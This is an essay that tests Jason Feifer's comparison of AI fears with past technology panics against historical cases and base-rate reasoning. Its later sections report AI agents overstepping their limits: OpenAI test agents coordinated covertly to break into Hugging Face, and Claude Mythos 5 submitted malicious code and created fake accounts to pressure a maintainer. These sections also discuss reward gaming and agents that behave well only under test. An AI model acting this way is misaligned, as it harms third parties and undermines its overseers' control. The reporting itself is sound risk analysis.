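# What Jason Feifer's comparison of AI fears with past technology panics leaves out about catastrophic risk

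## What Feifer says about technology fears and AI

Jason Feifer, editor in chief of *Entrepreneur*, an American magazine for business owners, says that each new technology provokes fears, that these fears are nearly always exaggerated, and that fears of AI fit the same pattern. He formerly hosted Pessimists Archive, a podcast about the fears that greeted inventions people now take for granted. He researched the podcast with Louis Anslow, the archive's founder. Feifer is also a keynote speaker and, according to his biography on Entrepreneur's *Jason Feifer* page, teaches adaptability to companies such as Google and Pfizer.

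Some people who work on AI fear a much larger harm than lost jobs or distracted children. Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Even someone who thinks this improbable may treat it as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome so severe that it can dominate a decision. Homeowners insure against fire for the same reason, without expecting one. Feifer's comparison of AI fears with past technology panics is a common reply to worries about AI in general. He developed it before ChatGPT existed, while writing about phones and social media.

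### The 2018 essay

Feifer made this argument in *Why do we keep panicking over tech?*, published in the Washington Post on 30 November 2018. He begins with the phonograph. According to an 1890 report in the New York Medical Journal, Philadelphia kept phonographs out of one of its parks for fear that they would "disseminate disease", by which the authorities meant injuries to the ear. In 1906 the composer John Philip Sousa wondered in Appleton's Magazine whether mothers would still sing their babies to sleep once a machine could do it, and expected the next generation to grow up as "human phonographs" with no soul. Feifer finds the same tone in modern magazine covers about Google and smartphones.

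Feifer and Anslow spent years reading old predictions of doom about dozens of innovations. Feifer concludes that people are poor at foreseeing an innovation's long-run effects, and that those effects are "almost never as bad as predicted". These two claims fit together less well than he suggests, because people who forecast badly can miss real harms as easily as they imagine false ones. Bad forecasting alone is therefore no reason for calm. The reassurance comes entirely from the track record, and so from the cases that he and Anslow collected. Feifer allows that maybe today's fears "will turn out to be justified", but adds that the record of technological fear-mongering is poor.

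Feifer also thinks that warnings can themselves do damage. One doctor in 1852 described women driven incurably insane by novels, and another in 1896 listed a displaced uterus among the dangers of cycling. Feifer believes the aim was to keep women away from books and out of the streets. These were false alarms in the strict sense, meaning that the harm would not have come even if nobody had acted on the warning. A harm can also fail to arrive because people heed a warning and fix the problem, and a century later the two outcomes look much alike.

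Feifer gives three reasons why people keep panicking about new technologies. The first is that they expect an innovation to destroy whatever it touches. In the 1920s, Princeton's dean blamed the car for eroding moral standards, since young people could now drive somewhere other than church on a Sunday. In the mid-nineteenth century, Scientific American published a complaint that chess was taking hours away from nobler studies. Feifer answers that a new technology almost never completely replaces what came before; for example, people drive to church as well as to other places.

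People also mistake a change in form for a loss of substance. When young people text instead of calling, their parents conclude that communication is dying, though their children are communicating all day in a form the parents don't recognise. Other opposition is protectionist. Drivers of horse-drawn cabs in eighteenth-century England did their best business in the rain, so they mocked the umbrella as effeminate. The American dairy industry disparaged margarine for similar reasons.

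These are plausible explanations of why someone might raise an alarm over something harmless, but they don't help us tell whether a particular alarm is false. A dairy farmer with butter to sell could still have been right about margarine, and the only way to find out was to study margarine.

Feifer ends the essay by arguing that because innovation is "always opposed but rarely stopped", people should give up on resistance and talk about sensible limits for children, or about making new kinds of transport safer. Five years later he gave almost the same advice about AI.

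### From the phonograph to ChatGPT

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and audiences soon began asking Feifer about it. He answered at length in an onstage conversation, *Change Is Inevitable and So Is AI. Are You Ready?* (2023), hosted by TriNet, which sells payroll and personnel services to small businesses. He discussed a wider range of topics with the author Ben Angel on the podcast Beyond Unstoppable (2024). That interview went online on 5 January 2024 but was probably recorded some months earlier, because in it Angel describes the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton as having recently left Google, which Hinton did in May 2023.

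When Angel remarks that the public feel like guinea pigs, Feifer replies that they always have been. He says people can tell themselves that "this time is different", but he doesn't believe it. He first compares AI to Samuel Morse's telegraph, which let information travel faster than a horse. Nobody knew what would follow, he says, and the only way to find out was to release it and watch. He then compares AI to the phonograph. Before it, people could hear music only with a musician in the room, and Feifer thinks hearing a recording for the first time was as radical as first encountering ChatGPT, "if not more radical".

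Angel objects that AI is spreading faster than the machinery of the Industrial Revolution did. Feifer agrees but says speed is relative, because the changes of that time felt just as fast to the people living through them. He may well be right, and that would explain why every generation thinks it is exceptional. But his point is about how new technology feels, and two inventions can astonish their first users equally yet differ enormously in how much damage they can do.

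Both conversations are mostly about work. Feifer's main argument draws on what economists call the lump of labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so that any work done by a machine or an immigrant is lost to everybody else. He supports it with historical examples, starting with the knitting machines that put hand knitters out of work. According to a knitting historian he telephoned, the knitters competed by inventing regional styles such as the Fair Isle sweater. Farm machinery freed time and money for a leisure economy that came to include professional baseball, which nobody looking at an early tractor could have foreseen. Sousa expected people to stop learning instruments once they owned phonographs, but Feifer says the number of learners went "wildly up". He also acknowledges the losses, calling unemployment a terrible disruption for the person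 who suffers it, and he expects AI to create winners and losers.

Feifer's "core bit", as he calls it, is a story from a law firm's retreat in San Francisco. The lawyers kept asking him about ChatGPT, and the chief executive later explained that they bill by the hour, so a tool that writes motions faster would leave them fewer hours to bill. Feifer was delighted. He argues that everybody hates billable hours but no firm had a reason to abandon them until now, so AI will break something "that was already broken". A firm that works twice as fast could take on clients who cannot afford a lawyer today. He says AI will also break term papers and online publishing, which he considers already broken. He regards term papers as a bad test of what a student has absorbed, and says most sites rewrite whatever is drawing readers to other sites.

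Feifer is modest about predicting the future in detail. Asked where the new jobs will come from, he told Angel "I can't tell the future and none of us can". On the TriNet stage he compared AI to a microwave oven, an amazing device that nobody uses to cook a gourmet meal, and he thought it entirely possible that most current predictions about AI would look wrong in ten or twenty years. He said it was too early to know whether AI was the most transformative technology of all. He would not yet let ChatGPT make financial decisions for him.

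Feifer says that nobody can see the future, but he told Angel he has "full confidence" that people will create better things and that comfort, ability and access will grow for everybody. He bases this confidence on human nature, arguing that brains are built to adapt. He told Chelsea Follett of Human Progress, a project of the Cato Institute, that adaptability was the biggest difference he had seen between entrepreneurs who built world-changing things and those left behind, and that people seem able to learn it. His 2022 book *Build for Tomorrow* turns the idea into a series of stages of change. His favourite hard case is the bubonic plague, to which he traces the employment contract.

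### The harms he has in mind

Feifer's examples concern jobs, media, schooling, morals and some nineteenth-century quack medicine. He hardly discusses extinction. It never comes up in the TriNet conversation, where the bleakest future he considers is the one in the film *Wall-E*, in which machines serve idle humans. He dismisses that future, arguing that people have had plenty of chances to become like that and have not.

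Feifer comes a little closer to discussing catastrophic risk in his interview with Angel. Angel mentions superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, but only to call it something of a distraction from the social changes that will arrive sooner. Feifer agrees and immediately returns to adaptability, talking about bicycles, novels and the number of jobs in America. He comes nearest to an argument about survival earlier in the interview, when he says, while talking about the Covid pandemic, that people have survived everything ever thrown at them because building is what humans do.

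One interviewer, the journalist Cal Fussman, did raise the risk to humanity when Feifer appeared on his podcast in July 2023. According to the episode note, Cal Fussman's *Jason Feifer*, Feifer calms fears of AI by pointing to panicked reactions to earlier innovations, while Fussman wonders about "baby steps toward the end of humanity". The note does not include Feifer's answer.

He was still drawing on the same history on 9 September 2024, in *AI*, an episode of the podcast A Fine Mess. The host, Sabrina Merage Naim, asked him what to learn from what the programme's description calls "cultural panics of the past". Her other guest, the AI researcher Meredith Broussard, discussed why human control over the technology leaves less to fear, a question closer to catastrophic risk. All these statements are more than two years old, and Feifer may have changed his mind since.

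### Andreessen and Anslow

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made a similar argument in an essay of nearly 7,000 words defending AI, published on 6 June 2023. He dismissed the "hysterical fear and paranoia" around AI and likened that fear to a "moral panic", as Guzman reported in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’* (2023). He pointed readers to Pessimists Archive for earlier panics and concluded, like Feifer, that people have had such fears before and little came of them.

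A moral panic is a wave of public alarm that exaggerates a threat to society's values or to vulnerable people. Anyone who calls fears of AI a moral panic therefore assumes they are exaggerated, which is the point in dispute. In the essay and the two long conversations, Feifer speaks more loosely of "technophobia", fear-mongering and, when he is annoyed, hysterics.

Anslow has taken a harder line than Feifer did in 2018. In the podcast episode *Why the AI Panic is a Lie (And It's a Good Thing)*, he argues that the hysteria over AI is about power and has little to do with safety, and he sorts opponents of new technology into "Seven Deadly Cynics", ranging from politicians to protectionists. Yet he seems to allow an exception. Stephen McBride, co-founder of the Rational Optimist Society, advertised another interview with him, in a notice titled *New Podcast*, as being about the only AI fear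 that deserves serious consideration. McBride does not name the fear in the notice, so Anslow may not have meant extinction. But if McBride described the interview fairly, Anslow, who founded the archive, does not think its history refutes every fear about AI.

### The argument in steps

Feifer tells stories and leaves his listeners to assemble the reasoning. Put in order, it goes roughly like this:

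1. People have feared one new technology after another, and nearly all of those fears were exaggerated.
2. Fears of AI belong to the same class as those earlier fears.
3. People adapt to new technology, often in ways that nobody foresaw.
4. Those who warn about AI are few, or stand to gain from the alarm.
5. Therefore effort should go into using AI well, and not into stopping it.

Feifer's argument is at its core a statistical inference. A reference class is the group of past cases used to predict the outcome of a new one, and a base rate is how often an outcome occurred within that class. If three of a hundred past technology scares had proved correct, someone who met a new scare of the same kind and knew nothing else about it should start by giving it about a 3% chance of being correct. Feifer never offers a number, so "almost never" has to serve as his base rate. This is still a reasonable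 way to begin, especially with something as vivid as ChatGPT was in 2023, because forecasters who ignore base rates tend to be carried away by the vivid details of the case in front of them.

The inference can fail if the count is wrong or if AI belongs in a different class. Feifer says much less about the second possibility. Whether AI belongs in a different class depends partly on its autonomy, which is a system's capacity to pursue a goal over many steps without a person choosing each one, and on its generality, which is the capacity to do many unrelated kinds of task. A phonograph had neither, because it only played the record that somebody put on it. Feifer tells Angel that AI is "interesting and different", but the differences he then mentions are in how it will shift jobs around.

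Even when a base rate is correct, the right response also depends on how bad the outcome would be. Few people would dismiss a 3% chance of extinction as they might a 3% chance that students will learn less from their term papers. Feifer's examples don't require him to say how he would treat the two risks differently.

Feifer argues that the old fears came to so little because people adapt, and he expects the same to happen again. Angel raises an obvious objection to his claim about who is doing the warning, which is that some of the alarmed people built the technology. Feifer answers that the word "experts" lumps sincere worriers together with people who profit from fear.

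Feifer's conclusion also rests on a claim separate from the history. He said at TriNet that people waste their energy debating whether a thing should happen after it has happened. Someone who thinks AI is very dangerous could accept that, since a person who is frightened of a technology has good reason to want a say in how others use it. The claim was also plainly true of ChatGPT. But catastrophic AI risk mostly concerns systems more capable than any that existed when Feifer was speaking, and whether anyone should build those was still an open question.

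## What the record of past technology fears shows

Feifer takes for granted that the fears he collected resemble past fears in general, and that AI belongs with them.

### Which past cases AI belongs with

The same event can be classified in various ways, and its probability can change with the classification. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A discussion on the web forum LessWrong, *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*, gives the example of a hiker who meets a bear, which is both a land mammal, most of which are harmless, and a predator, most of which are not. In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), Alan Hájek argues that the problem, usually associated with defining probability as a frequency, also affects rival accounts, including the view that a probability is a personal degree of belief. A forecaster therefore can't escape it by calling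 an estimate subjective.

A common remedy is to use the narrowest class that still contains plenty of cases. That works for the hiker, because people have met many bears. It works badly for AI, because almost no past cases share what is new about it. A class wide enough to give a reliable count therefore leaves out the features that frighten people.

Feifer groups AI with novels, phonographs and bicycles. The best argument for this grouping is in Grady and Castro's *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, which compares generative AI (systems that produce text, images or music on request) with printed books, recorded sound and film. All four have many uses, offer the public new kinds of content and make content much cheaper to produce. Fear of the three older media rose, peaked and faded as people got used to them. In the 1920s, newspapers blamed jazz for suicides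 and murder, and a Heidelberg physician blamed it for tooth decay.

These similarities are a good reason to expect complaints about AI's effect on art and young minds, and to discount some of them. They don't help much in judging whether people could lose control of an AI system, because films posed no such risk.

AI also resembles industrial products such as leaded petrol, which companies sold on a huge scale before anyone had measured the long-run effects. Specialists who warned about such products have often been right. We could also compare AI with technologies whose own makers thought them dangerous, such as nuclear weapons and recombinant DNA. These are the closest match for catastrophic AI risk, because there too people who understood the mechanism feared mass death. But there are only a handful of cases, with very different outcomes, so they give no usable base rate. We can't tell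 from the data which class to use. Fears about jazz and bicycles were mostly wrong, which is a reason to doubt that chatbots will rot children's minds but hardly any reason to doubt that AI could kill people.

### How Feifer chose his cases

The base rate is unreliable even for jazz and bicycles because of how Feifer picked his topics. In an interview for the Charles Koch Foundation's *Pessimists Archive* (2019), he said his "ground rule" was to cover only things that are now "totally settled", to the point where nobody remembers that anyone objected. Colleagues had to talk him into an episode on vaccines because people still argue about them. The podcast had covered 16 topics by then, and he thought it obvious that "if they were wrong then, today's people are likely wrong, too".

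The rule makes for entertaining episodes, but they can't show how often fears of technology prove right. Suppose forty of a hundred past fears proved right. An archive of only the fears that now look silly would draw from the other sixty, so every item in it would be a false alarm. If ninety had proved right, the archive would be smaller but would still contain only false alarms. Feifer's 2018 essay has the same fault, since he and Anslow had been reading about "innovations now taken for granted", which leaves out harmful products such as leaded petrol.

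Quillette's *The Fallacy of Techno-Optimism* (2019) quotes the question from the podcast's first episode, "Why can't we trust our own history?", and answers with leaded petrol and Freon, a refrigerant that damaged the ozone layer. In *Pessimists and Progress*, a review of the podcast in The American Scholar, the historian James McWilliams complained of "low hanging fruit", though he praised the bicycle episode for its sympathy towards people who had never travelled so fast. The Quillette essay goes too far when it calls the success of past technologies "simply irrelevant" to new kinds of problem, because its own examples also come from history.

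Even a complete archive of past fears would need rules for scoring each one as right or wrong. Sousa was wrong about lullabies, but he also complained that phonograph companies were reproducing composers' work without permission, which Grady and Castro accept was a legitimate issue. The Princeton dean who blamed cars for loosening morals was right that they would let young people go off unchaperoned, though most people today mind that less. An archivist could score either man as right or wrong, depending on which of his claims the archivist treated as the fear.

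A fair sample would start with the warnings and only then look at what became of them. A researcher might take every warning about a new technology from a fixed set of newspapers and scientific journals between 1900 and 1980, then record what harm each one predicted and by when, who gave it, on what evidence, and what anyone did about it. People worried about AI have called for a dataset of this kind. One of them asked around, found that nobody had built one, and proposed spending up to $20,000 to have researchers do so. The proposed dataset would record whether several people working on each technology had thought it dangerous, and whether their claims could have survived scrutiny at the time. In reply, someone raised the fear of runaway nanotechnology, a difficult case for people worried about AI.

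### Warnings that proved right

In December 1921 researchers at General Motors found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped car engines from knocking, a fault caused by fuel igniting too early. Kovarik recounts in *ETHYL* (2005) that scientists at MIT, Harvard and Yale warned the company about the compound before the product went on sale. So did Charles Kraus, who had worked on it for years and called it "a creeping and malicious poison". Lead accumulates in the body, so small daily doses can add up to a harmful one. When the US Public Health Service asked about the danger, Thomas Midgley, who ran the research, replied that the company had considered it very seriously, although "no actual experimental data has been taken".

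Sales of leaded petrol began in February 1923. In October 1924 five workers who made the additive at a New Jersey refinery died within a week after suffering violent delusions. Midgley poured the additive over his hands in front of reporters to show that it was safe, but New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey still banned sales. In May 1925 the Public Health Service called a conference of industry and health experts, and in 1926 it concluded that the diluted additive posed no immediate threat to the public. Within a few years nearly all American petrol contained lead.

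Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicted in 1925 that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be nearly universal "before the public and the government awakens to the situation". Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, report that hardly anyone outside the industry studied the question for several decades. American regulators drew up their first health-based limit in December 1973, according to Bridbord and Hanson's *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (2009). Children's blood lead levels fell as lead left the air. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol, stopped in 2021. The United Nations estimated that the worldwide phase-out prevents 1.2 million premature deaths a year, according to DW's *Last country halts the sale of leaded petrol* (2021).

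Henderson wasn't right about everything. He told newspapers that a faulty car on Fifth Avenue could release enough gas to cause mania in people along the street, and nothing like that happened. By 1950 an archivist could easily have classed the dispute as a settled fear. Americans forgot about it, and when companies went to court over the government's restrictions in 1974, none of the lawyers knew about the dispute of the 1920s. Feifer relies on enough time having passed to judge a fear, but fifty years were barely enough for leaded petrol.

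Midgley also invented chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, of which Freon is a brand. Manufacturers welcomed them around 1930 as a safe replacement for poisonous refrigerants, and more than forty years passed before anyone identified the danger to the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs were so stable that they would drift intact into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break chlorine atoms off them. A chlorine atom (Cl) destroys ozone (O₃) in two steps:

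Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine comes out of the second step unchanged, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. The United States banned CFCs in most aerosol sprays in 1978, and British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and later strengthened it into a phase-out.

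Molina and Rowland gave their warning before anyone had observed any damage, and people who warn of catastrophic AI risk are in the same position. The two chemists had an advantage, though, because they and others could test each step of the reaction in a laboratory.

Fears about nuclear weapons are harder to judge as right or wrong. In June 1945 a committee of scientists from the American bomb project, chaired by James Franck, warned that a surprise nuclear attack on Japan would lead to an arms race. That race followed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The nuclear war that many of the bomb's makers feared has not happened, perhaps because of deterrence and treaties, and perhaps partly because of luck. If the worst had happened, nobody would be judging predictions now. Because the danger remains, a collection limited to settled questions leaves it out, though it resembles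 catastrophic AI risk more closely than anything Feifer discusses.

### Alarms that came to nothing

Experts have also feared catastrophes that never came. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler, the leading advocate of building machines molecule by molecule, described how self-copying devices might escape and consume the living world, a scenario that became known as "grey goo". Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, publicised the fear in a 2000 *Wired* article, which Grady and Castro treat as a typical panic. Around 2005 one group of campaigners expected the technology within ten years and wanted a single international body to control it. The machines proved far harder to build than enthusiasts had expected, and Drexler later argued that nobody needed to build self-copying ones.

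The fear of self-copying machines supports Feifer's argument better than anything in his archive. The people who raised the alarm had technical training, they warned of extinction, and some of them later took up AI risk. Their fears didn't come true because the technology never arrived. That is a reason to distrust forecasts of what engineers will soon be able to build, but it doesn't show whether self-copying machines would have been safe. Anyone who uses this case to dismiss fears of AI needs to argue that AI will stall too, and so far AI has kept advancing.

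In 1974, as recombinant DNA techniques were coming into use, Paul Berg and other molecular biologists asked colleagues to hold off some experiments that moved genes between organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying antibiotic-resistance genes or tumour-virus genes might escape and spread. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed to restart most of the work under precautions matched to the estimated danger, including using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and began relaxing them within a few years.

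No epidemic followed, and laboratories have spliced genes under looser rules for decades. This is good evidence that most of the experiments were much safer than Berg's group feared. It is weaker evidence that the precautions were a mistake, because nobody knew in 1975 how safe the experiments were, and the pause lasted only about seven months.

### When a warning prevents the harm

We can't observe what would have happened without the Asilomar precautions, so we can't tell whether they prevented an epidemic. If they did, the warning will still look silly to someone who has forgotten the precautions, because no epidemic followed.

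Cured meat is a clear example. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites, which preserve bacon and ham, can form cancer-causing compounds in the body. In 1978 American regulators ordered producers to use less nitrite and add ingredients that block the reaction, but they didn't ban nitrites because they also prevent botulism. Residual nitrite in cured meat eventually fell to about a fifth of its earlier level. Twenty years after the order, two critics of regulation listed nitrites among the "greatest unfounded health scares of recent times".

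For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's 2013 report *Late lessons from early warnings*, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts for alleged cases of needless regulation. They found 88, most of them in a few books by critics of regulation. A case counted as a regulatory false positive only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and scientists had since established, with at least "high confidence" (67% or more), that the activity did not pose it. Hansen and Tickner checked each case against reviews by international panels, then national panels, then journal articles, and found that only four met both conditions.

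| Verdict | Meaning | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | Evidence of both a hazard and exposure to it | 28 | Acid rain |
| Jury still out | Evidence uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Unregulated alarm | Regulators never acted | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Risk defined too narrowly | Critics dismissed one harm and overlooked another | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Risk trade-off | Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites |
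| False positive | Regulators acted against a risk that was not there | 4 | Saccharin |

In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), the statistician Louis Anthony Cox objected that the criteria in an earlier version of the study labelled many uncertain risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm, for instance by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. He has a point, since the 28 "real" risks include the flavouring monosodium glutamate, which the US Food and Drug Administration regards as safe. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort some cases differently, but they stand by their main finding.

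The verdicts could also change. If all 32 undecided cases turned out harmless, the false positives would rise from 4 to 36, or 41% of the list. Hansen and Tickner also leave out scares that regulators ignored, so they don't count the false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, although it put parents off vaccinating their children. They would exclude most of Feifer's examples for the same reason.

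So the study can't give a base rate for technology fears, and it doesn't refute what Feifer says about popular ones. It does suggest that people who collect examples of needless fears collect some real dangers too. The critics' lists of false alarms included acid rain, global warming, lung cancer from second-hand smoke, and the destruction of the ozone layer, which a 1994 book dismissed seven years after the Montreal Protocol.

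One of the four genuine false positives began in January 1976, when a new flu virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one of them. It resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, and President Ford's expert advisers voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million Americans had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme after reports of 107 cases of a rare nerve disorder, six of them fatal. The pandemic never came. Hansen and Tickner think the decision to vaccinate was defensible given the stakes, but Feifer is right that warnings can do harm.

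### "Always opposed but rarely stopped"

Feifer's claim that innovation is "always opposed but rarely stopped" has the same sampling fault, because people never come to take for granted an innovation they stopped.

The first half of Feifer's claim is wrong. The New York section of the American Chemical Society gave Midgley a medal in December 1922, the year after he found the lead additive, and CFCs met little resistance for decades. The second half, that fear rarely succeeds, overlooks that governments eventually got rid of leaded petrol and nearly all CFCs. Fear also held back food irradiation, which kills bacteria in meat and spices. American regulators withdrew permission for irradiated bacon in 1968 and approved no further uses until the 1980s, and shoppers' reluctance kept irradiated food uncommon afterwards. Hansen and Tickner count food irradiation among their four false positives.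 The case supports Feifer's complaint that fear can keep useful things from people but contradicts his claim that it rarely succeeds. Nuclear power is a less clear example, because rising costs had led American utilities to postpone most of their planned reactors years before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

Feifer could fairly reply that nobody gave up cars or refrigerators. Manufacturers replaced one harmful ingredient and people kept driving, which is close to his own advice about making new technology safer. Scientific American's *In Defense of Outrage over New Technology* describes the same pattern, in which frightened people get angry and their anger forces a correction, though "not every time and not always promptly". On this account, alarm is part of how people adapt, and Feifer is wrong to treat it as an obstacle. The correction for leaded petrol took about half a century,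 and much of the lead is still in the soil.

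## Whether autonomous systems and irreversible losses break the comparison

People could correct the mistake of leaded petrol because most of them survived it. Its makers fought the regulators, but the petrol itself could not resist a ban. Feifer's confidence that people will adapt to AI depends on most people surviving any mistakes with it and on AI systems not resisting correction.

### What adaptation takes for granted

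In *Build for Tomorrow*, Feifer divides change into four stages. People panic, adapt, and then settle into a new normal. In the last stage, "wouldn't go back", they have gained something so valuable that they would refuse to go back to life without it. He wrote the book mainly for people whose jobs or businesses are changing, and it describes fairly well how someone gets used to a new career or a smartphone.

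Feifer's stages apply to AI only if it is a passive tool. On Beyond Unstoppable, he approvingly repeated the economist David Autor's remark that AI is a "plastic" technology, meaning that people can mould it. "It is whatever we make of it," Feifer said. The stages also require that people have time to correct mistakes and survive to reach the new normal. Feifer admits that "we don't have a game plan, but we've never had a game plan", which is tolerable when a failed first attempt does little damage.

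The benefits in Feifer's plague story depended on there being survivors. In March 2020, with no idea what Covid would do, he telephoned Andrew Rabin, a medieval scholar at the University of Louisville, and asked what good had come of the bubonic plague. Rabin told him that plenty had. Feifer says the plague killed more than 60% of Europe's population, though other estimates start at about a third. Lords who had relied on unpaid serfs now had to compete for them, so the serfs could demand wages or leave for the towns. Feifer omits some of the struggle, such as the English Parliament's attempt in 1351 to force wages back to their old level, but the labour shortage was real. He concludes that "good things happen out of very bad things".

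Wages rose because the plague killed many workers and left the rest with the same amount of land. If it had killed everyone, there would have been no labour shortage and no contracts. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a war killing 99% of humanity would be far closer to peace than to a war killing everybody, because the remaining 1% could rebuild. Humanity could recover from the plague in Feifer's example, but it could not recover from extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Everyone might survive a loss of control and get used to it, but they could not reverse it even if they wanted to.

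Feifer also takes comfort from Covid, which strained every part of society, "but it all held". Society did more or less hold against a virus that killed roughly 1% or less of the people it infected, and that is good evidence about how it handles shocks of that size.

### Why an agent differs from a phonograph

Sousa worried about what the phonograph would do to singing, but because the machine had no goals, he didn't have to consider how it would respond if someone tried to take it away.

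An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser. It has goals in a limited, practical sense, in that it chooses a step, checks the result and tries another route if the first one fails. The argument does not depend on the agent being conscious. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, says the same about his own fears in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025). He describes AI systems as grown more than made.

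He means that developers don't write an agent's goals into it directly. They let the system attempt tasks, score the attempts, and adjust its internal numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Training therefore strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, even if the developers didn't intend it. Clark's example is a boat-racing game that OpenAI used for an experiment in 2016. The agent learned to collect more points by circling in the middle of the course and hitting the same targets repeatedly. It bounced off walls, set itself on fire and never finished the race. Clark's colleague Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, loved the boat because it "explains the safety problem".

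Anyone watching that boat could see the fault. Safety researchers expect faults to become harder to see and to fix as agents become more able, for two reasons. First, an agent can do almost any task better with more access and computing power, and can do almost nothing once it is switched off, so a good enough planner might resist correction even if nobody trained it to. Second, an agent that can recognise a test might behave well only during tests. Volkswagen's engineers programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and run cleaner until it was over. Researchers fear that training could produce similar behaviour in an AI system without anybody programming it.

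Some of these steps have better support than others. Researchers have seen many agents like the boat, but it is only a prediction that a very capable agent would successfully resist correction. The argument shows how people could lose control, but not how likely that is.

AI's generality makes the problem worse, because nobody can test a system this general on everything it might do, and a fault in the model is present wherever people use it. Critics of the phonograph could list what it did. By contrast, Angel told Feifer on Beyond Unstoppable that because of AI he no longer needed the editor and researcher he used to hire for his books. He had also used it to check contracts and to work out from blood tests what was wrong with an animal. No earlier technology that people feared combined much generality with much autonomy. Electricity is general but has no autonomy, and a thermostat, which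 has a little, can only control the heating.

### Two incidents in 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. Three outside researchers then spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents had coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. According to InfoQ's summary of the findings, *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), roughly 700 agents took part, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They seem to have acted mainly to learn how the test was scored, which is similar to the boat's behaviour.

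That month the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a second case in its own tests. It had asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run it submitted malicious code to someone else's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

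Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations to find out why. Mythos 5 often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The conclusion was true in these tests, which makes those attacks less damning than the original. But the model also attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Teaching a model what counts as harm evidently doesn't guarantee that it will act on that knowledge. The researchers found similar but less pronounced results in other companies' models.

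Both incidents support the claim that agents can pursue a score or a target in ways their developers never intended, and they are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI is whatever people make of it. Neither incident was close to a catastrophe. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the test ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models.

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, argue that talk of rogue agents gives OpenAI a defence, and that investigators should instead ask what its managers decided and how they designed the test. They are right that a company is responsible for what it builds. But this gives little reassurance about catastrophic risk, because people will depend on the same companies taking precautions to keep more capable agents under control.

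AISI has since strengthened its monitoring and its containment of the models it tests, and Anthropic notes that internet access is no longer standard in those tests. Feifer would have predicted repairs like these, which AISI could make because people could recover from the first failure.

### What a clean record can prove

Suppose that an archivist had collected forty feared inventions and none had caused a catastrophe. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a formula for runs like this, known as the rule of succession. It puts the chance of a catastrophe from the next invention at

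(failures + 1) / (cases + 2)

where a failure is an invention that did cause a catastrophe. With no failures in forty cases the answer is 1/42, or about 2.4%.

The formula comes from averaging over everything the true rate might be. Call that rate *p*, and treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely at the start. The chance of forty harmless inventions in a row is (1 − *p*)⁴⁰, so high rates become very unlikely once the forty have passed safely. Weighting each possible rate by that chance gives

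∫ *p*(1 − *p*)⁴⁰ d*p* ÷ ∫ (1 − *p*)⁴⁰ d*p* = 1/1722 ÷ 1/41 = 1/42

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. Forty clean cases are enough to rule out a rate of one in three. They can hardly distinguish one in a thousand from zero.

The 2.4% figure is not a sound estimate of the danger from AI. The same calculation gives 2.4% for a new kind of umbrella, and it implies a 49% chance that at least one of the next forty inventions will be catastrophic. The problem is mostly the prior, the probability assigned before looking at the evidence. Laplace's rule assumes a 50% chance of catastrophe before any inventions have been observed. A sceptic might instead start at one in a thousand, as firmly as if they had already seen 998 harmless inventions. Either that prior or a larger class of cases sharply lowers the estimate.

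| Starting point | Harmless cases observed | Chance for the next one |
|---|---|---|
| Every rate equally likely | 40 | 1/42, or 2.4% |
| Every rate equally likely | 1,000 | 1/1,002, or 0.1% |
| About one in 1,000 | 40 | 1/1,040, or 0.1% |
| About one in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1/2,000, or 0.05% |

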